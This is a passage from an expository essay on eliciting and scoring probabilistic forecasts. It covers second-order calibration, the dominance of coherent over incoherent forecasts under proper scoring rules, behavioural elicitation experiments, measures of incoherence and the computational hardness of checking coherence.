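Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, extend the method to numerical quantities, such as measurements in a wind tunnel, where scientists repeat experiments anyway. They also prove that a copy of the first answer can't replace a real second answer. If the second toss of a coin is copied from the first, both are heads whenever the first is, so a learner that gives heads a probability of 1/2 also gives two heads a probability of 1/2. The calculated variance is then 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 for any coin with a mean of 1/2, which is the total uncertainty, with the two kinds still mixed together.

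Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that widely used second-order methods understate epistemic uncertainty because they leave out bias, the error that remains after averaging across training runs. The eight networks in the table illustrate this problem, since they can agree with one another and still be wrong.

In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) use pairs of outcomes to estimate how miscalibrated a learner's reported doubt is. They first add a little random noise to the learner's reports, because without some smoothing of this kind the error in the estimate may never disappear, however many pairs one collects. They then fit smooth curves that predict, from each noisy report, how often one outcome is positive and how often both are. With n pairs, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so cutting it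 to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many pairs. They prove that no method can do much better. The same curves can be used to correct the reports.

Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a test that needs only single outcomes. Among all cases where a learner reports a particular second-order distribution, the share of positive outcomes should match that distribution's mean. This is stricter than ordinary calibration because it would detect a learner whose 50% forecasts are right on average, but where the coins land heads 40% of the time when it reports a wide distribution and 60% when it reports a narrow one.

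But the test can't show that the amount of doubt is right. Suppose a learner has tested a thousand fair coins thoroughly, then reports Beta(1,1) for a random half of them and Beta(50,50) for the rest. It passes because both groups land heads half the time, which matches the mean of both reports. Hoarau proves more generally that if a learner passes, the spread of its reports carries no information about the outcome beyond what the mean provides. Tossing each coin twice would reveal the error, because the coins reported as Beta(1,1) should land heads both times a third of the time, but they do so only a quarter of the time.

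### Events that happen only once

Methods based on pairs need a second outcome, drawn independently from the same unknown probability. This is easy to get when a large model supplies the answers for training a smaller one, because we can query the large model repeatedly. It is also possible when predicting how people will label a picture. But Ahdritz and colleagues point out that a health outcome occurs only once per patient, and they regard this limitation as inherent in the task. Elections and tomorrow's weather have the same limitation.

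Copying the first outcome to get a second makes all the model's uncertainty look like ignorance. Taking the second outcome from a different patient also fails, because it hides the ignorance. Suppose half the scans in a group clearly call for a cast and half clearly don't, but the model can't tell them apart. Two outcomes for the same scan would always agree. If we pair scans at random, the outcomes agree only half the time, as they would if every scan were ambiguous, and the calculated variance falls from 1/4 to 0.

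A second doctor's opinion is another sample of what doctors think. It helps predict what other doctors will say, but two doctors can agree and both be wrong about whether the patient will recover.

The remaining option is to calculate the doubt from a prior. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about one's own uncertainty must be Bayesian, and that the prior will influence how much uncertainty the learner reports. A learner that starts from Beta(1,1) and sees 49 heads and 49 tails arrives at Beta(50,50) by arithmetic, without any incentive to be honest. But the result can be misleading if the assumptions are wrong. Johnson and colleagues show a Bayesian classifier that, after training on a large sample, reports little uncertainty about badly wrong probabilities because its prior excluded the true pattern. They could see the mistake because they had generated the data and knew the true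 probabilities.

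## What does an incoherent agent report when it is scored?

Suppose a forecaster has credence 0.6 that a bill will pass and 0.7 that it will fail, and her score is the sum of the Brier penalties on her two reports. If she reports those credences, her total penalty is 0.4² + 0.7² = 0.65 if the bill passes and 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.45 if it fails. Reporting 0.45 and 0.55 instead would lower the total by 0.045 in either case, to 0.605 if the bill passes and 0.405 if it fails.

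The better pair comes from de Finetti's geometric argument, which Schervish and colleagues recount. Her two reports can be plotted as the point (0.6, 0.7). The coherent pairs lie on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), whose ends represent the two possible results of the vote. Her total penalty is the squared distance from her point to the end that matches the result. If she moves to the nearest point on the line, (0.45, 0.55), she gets closer to both ends. By Pythagoras, each squared distance shrinks by the square of the distance she moved, 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045. Any other coherent pair that gives A a probability between 0.43 and 0.474 also has a lower penalty than hers, whichever way the vote goes.

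### The general theorem

In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) extended the argument to every continuous, strictly proper scoring rule and every finite list of events. For any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a strictly lower total penalty in every possible outcome. Compared with any given alternative, a coherent set has a strictly lower total penalty in at least one outcome.

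The claim about coherent forecasts follows from strict propriety. A coherent set of forecasts agrees with some probability function. Under that function, each forecast in the set uniquely minimizes the expected penalty for its event. Any different set therefore has a higher expected total penalty, so it must score worse than the coherent set in at least one possible outcome.

For incoherent forecasts, the proof replaces squared distance with a Bregman divergence. The divergence is defined using the negative of the penalty that an honest forecaster with credence p expects. Under a strictly proper rule, the graph of this quantity against p is a curve that bends upward. The Bregman divergence from a reported number x to another number y is the height of the curve at y above the tangent drawn at x. For the Brier score, the curve is p² − p and the divergence is (y − x)², the ordinary squared distance.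 For any continuous, strictly proper rule, the total penalty equals the total divergence from the reports to the truth values, apart from a term that the forecaster cannot influence.

Divergences lack some properties of distances, but they satisfy the inequality form of Pythagoras's theorem that the proof needs. If the forecaster replaces her credences with the coherent set that has the smallest divergence from them, her penalty falls by at least that divergence in every outcome. Under the logarithmic score, the nearest coherent pair to 0.6 and 0.7 is about 0.445 and 0.555, and moving to it lowers her penalty by about 0.095 whether or not the bill passes.

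Switching to a coherent forecast can lower the penalty more in some outcomes than in others. Predd and colleagues consider a forecaster who gives 0.95 to an event E and 0.55 to an event F, although E cannot happen without F. Under the Brier score, the nearest coherent forecast is 0.75 for each. It lowers the total penalty by 0.08 if both events happen or neither does, and by 0.48 if F happens without E.

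The coherent rival depends on which forecasts count towards the total. Schervish and colleagues give an example that we can restate as an election with three candidates. A forecaster is certain that candidate 1 will win and also certain that candidate 3 will win, but gives only 0.1 to "1 or 2" and 0.1 to "2 or 3". If candidate 3 wins, her total penalty on "3" and "1 or 2" is only 0.01, so to beat her on that pair whoever wins, a rival must give "1 or 2" less than 0.1. By the same reasoning, a rival that always beats her on "1" and "2 or 3" must give "2 or 3" less than 0.1. No coherent forecaster can do both, because at least one of "1 or 2" and "2 or 3" must be true. So although some coherent set of forecasts always beats hers on all four taken together, no single coherent set always beats hers on each of the two pairs.

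### Why jumps in the score matter

Schervish and colleagues use the same two numbers, 0.6 and 0.7, to show what can go wrong when a score isn't continuous. They modify the Brier score by adding 0.5 to the penalty for any report on the wrong side of one half, counting a report of exactly one half as a "no". The modified score is still strictly proper. Both of the forecaster's numbers are above one half, so the extra 0.5 applies to exactly one of them whether or not A happens. Her total penalty is 1.15 if A happens and 0.95 if it doesn't.

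No coherent pair dominates this pair. A coherent pair other than 0.5 and 0.5 has one number on each side of 0.5, so it incurs the surcharge either twice or not at all, and when it incurs it twice, its total exceeds 1.5. The pair 0.5 and 0.5 has a total of 1 in both outcomes, which is worse than 0.95.

A lottery over coherent pairs still beats her incoherent forecast. Her pair, 0.55 and 0.65, receives a total penalty of 1.125 if A happens and 0.925 if it does not. If she instead reports 0.49 and 0.51 with probability 0.6, and 0.51 and 0.49 otherwise, her average total penalty is about 1.10 if A happens and 0.90 if it does not. Schervish and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper rule whose penalties are bounded below and continuous at a perfect forecast, every incoherent set of forecasts receives a higher penalty in every outcome than some lottery over coherent sets.

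The lottery works because it fills a gap in the scores that coherent forecasts can achieve. If we plot the total penalty when A happens against the total when it does not, for every coherent pair, the Brier score gives an unbroken curve. The surcharge splits that curve into two arcs with a single point between them, and an incoherent forecast can score just above the gap, where only a lottery can beat it. For rules with finite penalties, some coherent forecast dominates each incoherent one exactly when the coherent forecasts' scores come arbitrarily close to every point on the lower edge of what lotteries over them can achieve. Some discontinuous rules meet this condition, such as a Brier score with a surcharge for giving probability 0 to an outcome that then occurs.

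Predd and colleagues also assume that the total penalty is a sum, with one term for each event. Pruss (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, removed that assumption and showed that the result holds for any strictly proper way of scoring a whole set of forecasts, if there are finitely many possible outcomes and the penalties vary continuously across the coherent sets of forecasts. Richard Pettigrew had announced this more general result earlier, with a proof that Pruss judged deficient. Michael Nielsen found a different proof at about the same time as Pruss.

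### Three reports from one pair of credences

Dominance gives the forecaster a reason not to report 0.6 and 0.7 together, but an elicitor can't use it to predict what she will report instead, because there are many coherent pairs and most of them don't dominate hers. If the elicitor asks only about A, dominance doesn't apply, because under a strictly proper rule no number scores better than another both when A is true and when A is false.

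Her expected penalty depends on whether she weights the bill's failure by 1 − 0.6 or by 0.7, so we need to know her decision rule to predict her report.

Suppose she considers only the event in the question and takes the chance that it doesn't happen to be one minus her credence in it. She then calculates each answer as a coherent forecaster would, so she reports 0.6 for A and 0.7 for not-A. The elicitor learns both credences and can see that they conflict. She doesn't notice that another pair of reports dominates hers, because she handles one question at a time, as a language model does when the questions come in separate prompts. If she had to choose both reports together to minimize their total penalty, this rule would give her no answer, since it implies a chance of 0.6 for A on one question and 0.3 on the other.

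Suppose instead that she weights each outcome by her own credence in it. She then minimizes 0.6(1 − x)² + 0.7x². The slope of this expression is −1.2(1 − x) + 1.4x, which is zero at x = 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. For not-A she reports 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. The two reports sum to 1, because dividing both weights by 1.3 turns them into probabilities without changing which report is best. The same argument applies to every strictly proper rule. An elicitor would take her for a coherent forecaster with a credence of 0.46 in A.

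She might also maximize Choquet expected utility. Under this rule, she ranks the outcomes from best to worst and gives the best one a weight equal to her credence in it. The weight of each further outcome is her credence that it or a better one will happen, minus her credence that a better one will happen. The weights add up to 1 even when her credences in the individual outcomes don't, because her credence that some outcome will happen is 1.

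Which outcome is better for her depends on her report. If she reports less than one half, her penalty is smaller when A doesn't happen, so not-A gets its full weight of 0.7 and A gets the remaining 0.3. She minimizes 0.3(1 − x)² + 0.7x², which has its minimum of 0.21 at x = 0.3. If she reports more than one half, her penalty is smaller when A happens, so A gets its full weight of 0.6 and not-A gets 0.4. The best report in that range is 0.6, with a value of 0.24. Since 0.21 is lower, she reports 0.3 for A. The same calculation gives a report of 0.7 for not-A.

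| How she weights the outcomes | Report for A | Report for not-A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in the event asked about, and 1 minus it | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Her own credence in each outcome | 0.46 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Choquet weights | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

Only the forecaster who takes one question at a time reveals that her credences are incoherent. The Choquet forecaster reports the same numbers as a coherent forecaster with a credence of 0.3 in A, so her credence of 0.6 in A can't be recovered from her reports. Her reports also don't dominate the pair 0.6 and 0.7, because their penalty if A happens is 0.98, compared with 0.65 for that pair. The normalized pair, 0.46 and 0.54, does dominate it, but normalizing doesn't always produce a dominating pair. If A happened, credences of 1 and 0.1 would receive a penalty of 0.01, while the normalized pair would receive about 0.017.

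The Choquet forecaster here is optimistic. Her weight on A is 0.3 when A is the worse outcome and 0.6 when it is the better one, so she judges each report by the most favorable probability between 0.3 and 0.6. If her credences added up to less than 1, say 0.3 in A and 0.4 in not-A, she would follow Γ-maximin, judging each report by the least favorable probability in the same range, and would report 0.5 for both. Some theories build up the weights for losses from the worst outcome instead of the best, and under those theories a forecaster with credences of 0.6 and 0.7 would also report 0.5.

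An elicitor who knew that the agent used Choquet weights could recover both of her credences with the separate lower and upper scores of Seidenfeld and colleagues, because the extra 1 in each score keeps the ranking of the outcomes fixed. Under the lower score, A keeps its weight of 0.6 and she reports 0.6. Under the upper score, not-A keeps its weight of 0.7 and she reports 0.3 for A. Her "lower" answer is higher than her "upper" one, which exposes the incoherence. Decision theorists call options comonotonic if the outcomes have the same ranking under each option. *Comonotonic proper scoring rules to measure ambiguity and subjective beliefs* (2010) observes that earlier corrections for nonlinear utility still assumed that people maximize expected utility.

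The same pair of questions would not work on a forecaster who weights each outcome by her own credence. The extra 1 changes her expected penalty by the same amount for every report, so she would answer 0.46 both times.

### Does the Brier score reward incoherent believers for lying?

John Norton uses the report of 0.46 to object to accuracy-first epistemology. His paper *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* derives the normalized report for any number of outcomes. He concludes that the Brier score "rewards subjects for lying", because a believer whose credences are not probabilities scores best by presenting them as probabilities. This incentive does no harm when the elicitor already knows that the credences are coherent. But accuracy-first philosophers use the same scores to argue that credences ought to be coherent, and Norton says that in choosing these scores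 they assume their conclusion.

The dominance argument depends on the score. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must occur and a believer has the same credence x in each. Whichever one occurs, her total penalty under the Brier score is (1 − x)² + 2x², which is lowest at x = 1/3. If we cube the absolute errors instead of squaring them, the total is (1 − x)³ + 2x³, which is lowest at about x = 0.414. Credences of 0.414 in each outcome are incoherent because they add up to 1.24, but under the cubed score their penalty is 0.343 whichever outcome occurs, compared with 0.370 for the coherent credences of 1/3.

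Norton shows that powers above 2 favor credences that add up to more than 1, while powers between 1 and 2 favor credences that add up to less. With 28 outcomes and a power of 4, the best equal credence is 1/4, for a sum of 7. Even a power of 2.01 favors a sum slightly above 1. A power of one half rewards extremes, so with two outcomes, a credence of 0 in both or 1 in both scores better than 0.5 in both.

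All these rules give a smaller penalty to credences closer to the truth. Norton concludes that accuracy alone settles very little, and that the strictly proper rules are a small, specially selected group. Once we choose the penalty that applies if an event doesn't happen, strict propriety determines the penalty that applies if it does, up to an added constant. For example, the cubic score from an earlier section pairs 2x³ if the event doesn't happen with 1 − 3x² + 2x³ if it does. Pairing 2x³ with 2(1 − x)³ would not be proper, though it looks just as natural.

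The complaint about lying is weaker than the complaint about selection. Norton's derivation uses the believer's credences as weights, so it applies only to someone who uses them that way. With the same credences, a forecaster who takes one question at a time does best to report 0.6 honestly, while the Choquet forecaster moves to 0.3, and neither is the normalized number. An accuracy-first philosopher can also reply that the dominance argument compares two belief states outcome by outcome, without any report or expected penalty, so the believer can follow it without deciding how to weight anything.

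Norton describes a series of attempts to justify the choice of score. Joyce's 1998 proof relied on six conditions, one of which, Symmetry, excludes every power except 2. Norton sees no independent reason for Symmetry, and Joyce later conceded that the conditions were "not all well justified". Pettigrew's 2016 defense assumes, among other things, that total inaccuracy is the sum of the inaccuracies of the separate credences. Norton asks why five errors of 0.1 should count the same as four errors of 0.01 and one of 0.46.

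Joyce's later argument for strict propriety assumes much less. One premise is that a rational believer should not expect any other credences to be more accurate than her own. The other is that any coherent set of credences could be the right one to have. If you know that a die is fair, for example, you should have a credence of 1/6 in each face, and other known chances would call for other credences. A measure of accuracy therefore must not rule out any coherent credences in advance. The two premises together require a strictly proper score, and the dominance theorem then rules out incoherent credences.

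Norton answers that the measure is required to accommodate only probabilities. If it also had to accommodate some incoherent credences, the argument would fail. But the fair die gives us a reason to accommodate credences of 1/6 without presupposing that all credences must be coherent, and nobody has described a comparable case that calls for a credence of 0.6 in a bill's passing and 0.7 in its failing. Norton does have a point about the premise that a believer should expect her own credences to be the most accurate. We can test whether a coherent believer meets this standard because we know how to calculate what she expects. For an incoherent believer, that calculation has no settled meaning, so we can't test whether she meets it.

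The charge of circularity therefore succeeds against anyone who claims that closeness to the truth is enough to require coherence, but someone who already accepts both of Joyce's premises can keep the conclusion. Neither side's argument helps an elicitor, who still has to find out how the forecaster weights the outcomes.

### Correcting reports by studying the person

Economists usually assume that a person has a probability in mind and ask why she reports a different number. One reason is risk aversion. Suppose a forecaster receives 1 minus her Brier penalty in money, and her satisfaction grows with the square root of the amount. If her credence is 0.8, her best report is about 0.74, because a less extreme report makes her payment less variable.

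*A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) corrects for this by measuring how each person responds to known probabilities. The subject first reports on events whose probabilities she has been told, under the same quadratic payment as in the main task. This yields a curve that links each true probability to the number she reports. She then judges statements whose truth she doesn't know. The instructions give the example that snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861. If she reports 0.74 and her curve links that report to a true probability of 0.8, the corrected figure is 0.8.

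The method works even if she doesn't maximize expected utility. She may, for instance, be a Choquet forecaster who knows the probability is 0.8 but gives the better outcome a weight of 0.8² = 0.64. She then reports 0.64, and the curve corrects this as easily as it corrects risk aversion.

The correction works only if the curve gives a different report for each probability. Among 93 subjects who faced known probabilities from 0.05 to 1, 15.3% of the reports were exactly 0.5, when 5% should have been. The forecaster who squares her probabilities shows how this can happen. When the probability is 0.7, her weight on the better outcome is only 0.49, so she has no reason to report above 0.5, and a similar calculation shows that she has no reason to report below it. She reports 0.5 for every probability from about 0.29 to 0.71, and no correction can recover the original probability. Adding a constant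 to one of the two penalties prevents this bunching, because one outcome is then better whatever she reports. She would report 0.49 for a probability of 0.7, and the experimenter could work backward to 0.7.

Loss aversion produces a flat stretch too. A report of one half guarantees a Brier penalty of 0.25. Suppose the forecaster treats any higher penalty as a loss and gives losses twice the weight of gains. Moving her report slightly above one half lowers the penalty a little if the event happens and raises it by about the same amount if it does not. The move is therefore worthwhile only if she thinks the event is more than twice as likely to happen as not. The same reasoning applies below one half, so she reports exactly one half for every credence between 1/3 and 2/3. The experimenter could cancel the effect by halving the losses, but only by assuming that she compares penalties with 0.25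 and counts losses double.

The correction by known odds also assumes that people treat their own uncertain judgments as they treat stated odds, and Ellsberg's urn suggests that many don't. If someone dislikes betting on unfamiliar events, her corrected figures for snow and no snow might be 0.3 and 0.5. The curve can't show whether the missing 0.2 comes from her beliefs or from her dislike of the bet. Offerman and colleagues present this partly as an advantage, because researchers can use proper scoring rules to measure attitudes to ambiguity.

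### Paying in chances instead of money

Another approach avoids measuring each person's attitude to risk. It offers only two possible payments and uses a proper score to set the chance of getting the larger one. Sandroni and Shmaya point out that this gives an expert a reason to be truthful even if nobody knows her attitude to risk. With only two amounts at stake, every expected-utility maximizer who prefers the larger one wants the highest chance of getting it.

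The method assumes that the forecaster can combine the chance of the event with the chance of winning after it, and that she cares only about the combined figure. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, found evidence that such payments make people behave as if their utility were linear. They also identified some preferences outside expected-utility theory for which the method still works. The method does not resolve incoherence, because a forecaster with credences of 0.6 and 0.7 still has to choose weights before she can calculate her chance of winning.

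Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this kind of payment, known as the binarized scoring rule, on a question where they knew what honest subjects should report. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the probability that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked how likely it was that the urn was red. A student who reported q won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. Each version of the experiment had about sixty students, who each answered ten such questions. All the students read that an accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning.

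The versions differed in how much students saw about the payments. Some students saw the chances of winning for each possible report. Others also had a calculator that combined those chances into one overall figure. A third group saw no numbers except the prize. The table gives the share of reports that differed from the probability the students had just read.

| What the students saw | All questions | Probability of 0.5 | Other probabilities |
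|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Chances of winning and a calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| No chances of winning | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

Students were about twice as likely to misreport when they could see the incentives. Their wrong answers missed by 0.167 on average, which is more than a small slip. When the true probability was not one half, 54% of the wrong answers lay between the truth and one half, and 33% lay between the truth and the nearer extreme. In another version, the students learned their chances of winning gradually, from feedback after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

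The payments help explain why reports are pulled toward one half. A student who knows that the probability of red is 0.8 and reports 0.8 has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. If she reports 0.7, those chances become 91% and 51%, and her overall chance falls only from 84% to 83%. A report of one half guarantees a 75% chance whichever urn it is, and some students said afterward that they had stayed at one half for that reason.

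As the theory behind the payments would suggest, the students' attitudes to risk did not predict who would misreport. The calculator eliminated the pull toward one half, so part of the problem was that students had trouble combining the chances. But even with the calculator, they misreported two fifths of the probabilities other than one half. Danz and colleagues also dropped the question about beliefs, told students the probability of red, and let them choose among the pairs of winning chances. Most still did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning.

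These errors can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women, using the binarized rule to measure how highly participants ranked themselves. When participants didn't see the quantitative incentives, men were more overconfident than women, and this helped explain the difference in entry, as in the original experiment. When participants saw the incentives, their reports bunched toward the middle, and both findings disappeared.

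Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) concluded in their later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, that the incentives in the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs discourage honest reports. Hiding the numbers produced the most accurate answers in the urn experiment, but the students had to believe the statement that honesty would pay. Only one of the sixty who saw no numbers asked to see the details. Their honesty came from trust in the experimenter, so they could have given the same answers under an improper scoring rule.

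## Can incoherence be measured, and can coherence be computed?

A forecaster who gives 0.6 to a bill's passing and 0.7 to its failing is incoherent. So is one who gives 0.6 and 0.41, and so is one who is certain of both. All three violate the probability axioms, but the second forecaster's credences add up to 1.01, just over the required 1, while the third's add up to 2. A measure of incoherence should reflect these differences in degree. One family of measures uses the money a gambler could be sure of winning from each forecaster, and another uses the distance from the forecaster's credences to the nearest coherent ones.

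### Guaranteed loss

The forecaster is sure to lose 0.30 if she buys a ticket on each outcome at her own prices. With tickets a hundred times as large, she would lose 30, though her credences would be the same. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, therefore divide the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets. The forecaster's rate of incoherence is the highest ratio the gambler can achieve by choosing the stakes.

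The size of a bet could mean its stake (what the ticket pays), the most she could lose on it, or the most the gambler could lose on it. For a ticket that pays 1 and costs her 0.60, these are 1, 0.60 and 0.40. With several bets, one can add up their sizes or take the largest. These choices give six rates. For credences of 0.6 and 0.7, equal stakes maximize all six.

| Size of a bet | Loss divided by the sum of the sizes | Loss divided by the largest size |
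|---|---|---|
| Stake | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Her greatest possible loss | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| The gambler's greatest possible loss | 0.43 | 0.75 |

The choice of divisor matters even more for credences in impossible things. Suppose she would pay 0.01 for a ticket on a contradiction. She is bound to lose the whole price, so dividing by her greatest loss gives a rate of 1, and it would still be 1 if she had paid 0.90. The gambler can't lose anything, so dividing by his greatest loss makes the rate infinite. Dividing by the stake gives 0.01 for the first ticket and 0.90 for the second, which fits intuition better. But Schervish and colleagues had found no practical interpretation for that version, whereas the other two correspond to the deposits each side would need to cover its bets.

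### Distance to the nearest coherent credences

Any coherent pair of credences in the bill's passing and failing has the form x and 1 − x. If distance means the sum of the two changes she would have to make, she is 0.3 from coherence, and every x from 0.3 to 0.6 gives an equally close pair. If it means the larger of the two changes, the distance is 0.15, and the nearest pair is 0.45 and 0.55. The straight-line distance is about 0.21, and the nearest pair is again 0.45 and 0.55, the pair that lowered her Brier penalty however the vote went.

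The distances of 0.15 and 0.3 are also the two rates in the top row of the table. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, prove that this match holds in general. If the stakes may add up to at most 1, a gambler's largest guaranteed profit equals the smallest possible value of the forecaster's largest change. If each stake may be at most 1, it equals the smallest possible sum of changes. Finding the gambler's best bets and finding the forecaster's smallest repair are dual linear programs, so they have the same optimal value.

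The rate of 0.23 is also the fraction by which she could cut both credences to become coherent. This is the same as dividing each by 1.3, which gives 0.46 and 0.54.

The version that caps each stake adapts a proposal by the philosopher Julia Staffel, who allowed only stakes of −1, 0 and 1. De Bona and Finger show that some incoherent credences are not vulnerable to any Dutch book limited to those stakes, so their version allows any stake from −1 to 1.

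### When the measures disagree

Suppose a second forecaster has credences of 0.6 and 0.65 in the two outcomes of each of two unrelated bills. Dividing the guaranteed loss by the total stake gives 0.15 for the first forecaster and 0.125 for the second. Betting on both bills instead of one doubles the second forecaster's loss and total stake, so the rate stays at 0.125. If each stake is instead capped at 1, the gambler can take 0.30 from the first forecaster and 0.50 from the second, which makes the second the more incoherent. The total-stake rate measures only a person's worst inconsistency, while the capped version adds up all of them.

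Dividing by the total stake can make some credences irrelevant. In an example from Schervish and colleagues, exactly one of three events must happen, and the bookie will buy tickets on them at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7. Selling the bookie all three tickets gives a rate of 0.6/3 = 0.2, but leaving out the 0.1 ticket gives a higher rate of 0.5/2 = 0.25.

No measure of incoherence can have every property one might want. Suppose someone gives 0.51 to "A and B", 0.5 to "A but not B" and 0.8 to A. The first two credences conflict because they add up to more than 1, but the 0.8 is compatible with either of them alone, so one might want the measure to ignore it. Now let the 0.51 fall gradually to 0.5. The conflict between the first two disappears, so a continuous measure that ignores the 0.8 must fall to zero. But the three credences are still incoherent, because the first two now imply that A is certain.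 De Bona and Finger conclude that no measure can be continuous, be zero only for coherent credences, and also ignore credences like the 0.8. They weaken the last requirement.

De Bona and Staffel argue that people who can't be perfectly coherent ought to be approximately so. Babic objects that learning by Bayes's rule can make an incoherent person more incoherent, depending on the data, so comparing people by how incoherent they are is too sensitive to luck.

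For example, suppose someone gives 0.5 to a committee approving a bill, but 0.3 to "approved and then passed" and 0.3 to "approved and then failed". She also gives 0.5 to the committee rejecting it, with 0.25 each for the bill then passing and failing. Changing her credences by a total of 0.1 would make her coherent. If the committee rejects the bill, she divides 0.25 by 0.5 and gives 0.5 to each result, so she is coherent. If it approves the bill, she divides 0.3 by 0.5 and gives 0.6 to each, so the total change she needs doubles to 0.2.

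### Checking coherence on a computer

The conflict between 0.6 and 0.7 is easy to see. It is harder to tell whether A can have probability 0.8, B 0.3, and "if A then B" 0.6, where the conditional is false only when A is true and B is false. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, take this question from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson.

There are four truth assignments, depending on which of A and B are true. The credences are coherent if we can give these assignments nonnegative weights that add up to 1, so that each claim's credence equals the total weight of the assignments that make it true. The conditional has credence 0.6, so the weight on "A but not B" must be 0.4. Since A has credence 0.8, that leaves 0.4 for "A and B". But B has credence 0.3, so the weight on "B but not A" would have to be −0.1, and the credences are incoherent.

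The same method works for any list of claims. It uses a linear program with one unknown weight for each truth assignment and one equation for each claim. To measure incoherence instead of just detecting it, one allows an error in each equation and minimizes the total or largest error. For Nilsson's three credences, the smallest total error is 0.1, which she could split into three changes of about 0.033.

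Coherence is hard to compute because there are so many unknowns. With n basic propositions there are 2ⁿ truth assignments, which is 1,024 for ten, over a million for twenty, and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. A short certificate can confirm a "yes" answer quickly, but finding the answer is at least as hard as solving any other problem with that property. If m credences are coherent, some solution gives positive weight to at most m + 1 truth assignments, which keeps the certificate short. A person with 20 credences about a hundred propositions could prove her coherence with at most 21 assignments, if she could find them. The problem is hard because it includes ordinary logical satisfiability as a special case. If every credence is 1, the credences are coherent only if all the claims can be true together.

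Checking coherence remains hard even if each claim involves at most two basic propositions, where ordinary satisfiability is easy. The proof turns a coloring puzzle into a set of credences. Suppose someone gives each point in a network a credence of 1/3 of being red, 1/3 of being green and 1/3 of being blue. She is also certain that no point has two colors and that no two linked points have the same color. If her credences are coherent, every truth assignment with positive weight describes a legal coloring. If there is a legal coloring, rotating its three colors gives two more, and a weight of 1/3 on each of the three colorings fits all her credences. So she is coherent exactly when three colors are enough to color the network, and deciding whether they are enough is a well-known NP-complete problem.

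A gambler faces a related difficulty in showing that a set of bets is a Dutch book, because he has to find the truth assignment in which his opponent does best and show that she still loses. This amounts to finding the assignment that maximizes the total weight of the satisfied claims. Georgakopoulos and colleagues use this connection to solve some special cases quickly, such as claims about pairs of propositions whose links form no loops.

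These results concern the worst case. De Bona and Finger report that programs that generate truth assignments only as needed can handle thousands of probabilities, and that measuring the total miss takes about as long as checking coherence.

### An uncomputed digit of π

The linear program treats basic propositions as independent unless a claim on the list connects them, but mathematical statements are connected whether or not anyone has noticed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't computed the digit would sensibly give this claim a credence of 0.1. But if the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic, so a coherent person must be at least as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If it is false, her credence must be 0. Coherence in this strong sense requires logical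 omniscience, which means being certain of every logical consequence of what one accepts.

No program, however powerful, can compute coherent credences for all arithmetical statements and give 1 to every theorem. Suppose one did. We could then write a second program, M, that uses it to find the credence in the statement "M outputs 0", because a program can contain a description of its own code. M then outputs 1 if that credence is above one half, and 0 otherwise.

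M always finishes, and arithmetic can prove the result of any computation that finishes. If M outputs 0, then "M outputs 0" is a theorem and has credence 1, but M outputs 0 only if that credence is one half or less. If M outputs 1, the statement is refutable, so coherence requires a credence of 0, but M outputs 1 only if the credence is above one half. Both cases are contradictory, so if arithmetic is consistent, the first program can't exist.

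Each requirement is easy to meet without the other. A program could assign probability 1 to every statement, theorem or not. Another program could treat every statement that isn't built from others by "and", "or" and "not" as an independent coin toss. Its probabilities would be coherent with respect to those connectives but reflect no mathematical knowledge.

### Rates of incoherence as a guide

The statistician L. J. Savage asked how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn just by thinking or computing. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) propose using rates of incoherence as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics. Under this proposal, the person with a credence of 0.1 in the digit is incoherent to some degree, and computing the digit removes the incoherence.

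Their earlier paper shows how someone who is already incoherent can use a rate to form new opinions. Suppose our forecaster has to price a contract that pays 1 if the bill passes and 2 if it fails. Her credences of 0.6 and 0.7 already give her a rate of 0.23, relative to the money she could lose. Any price from 1.4 to 1.7 leaves that rate unchanged, but 1.8 would raise it to 0.29. She can therefore extend her opinions to new questions without becoming more incoherent, even if she can't correct the old ones.

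But a rate doesn't determine which price in that range she should choose, and in mathematics she may be unable to calculate the rate. If her only credence about the digit is 0.1 that it is a 7, her distance from coherence is 0.9 if the digit is a 7 and 0.1 if it isn't, and she doesn't know which.

Some rates are also lower for more foolish credences. If coherence requires certainty about arithmetic truths, the only coherent credences about the digit are 1 for the correct value and 0 for the other nine. Someone who gives each of the ten values 0.1 has to change one credence by 0.9, so the rate relative to total stakes is 0.9. Someone who gives each value 0.5 has to change each credence by only 0.5, so her rate is 0.5, although her ten credences add up to 5. The sum of the changes ranks them more sensibly, since it is 1.8 for the first person and 5 for the second.

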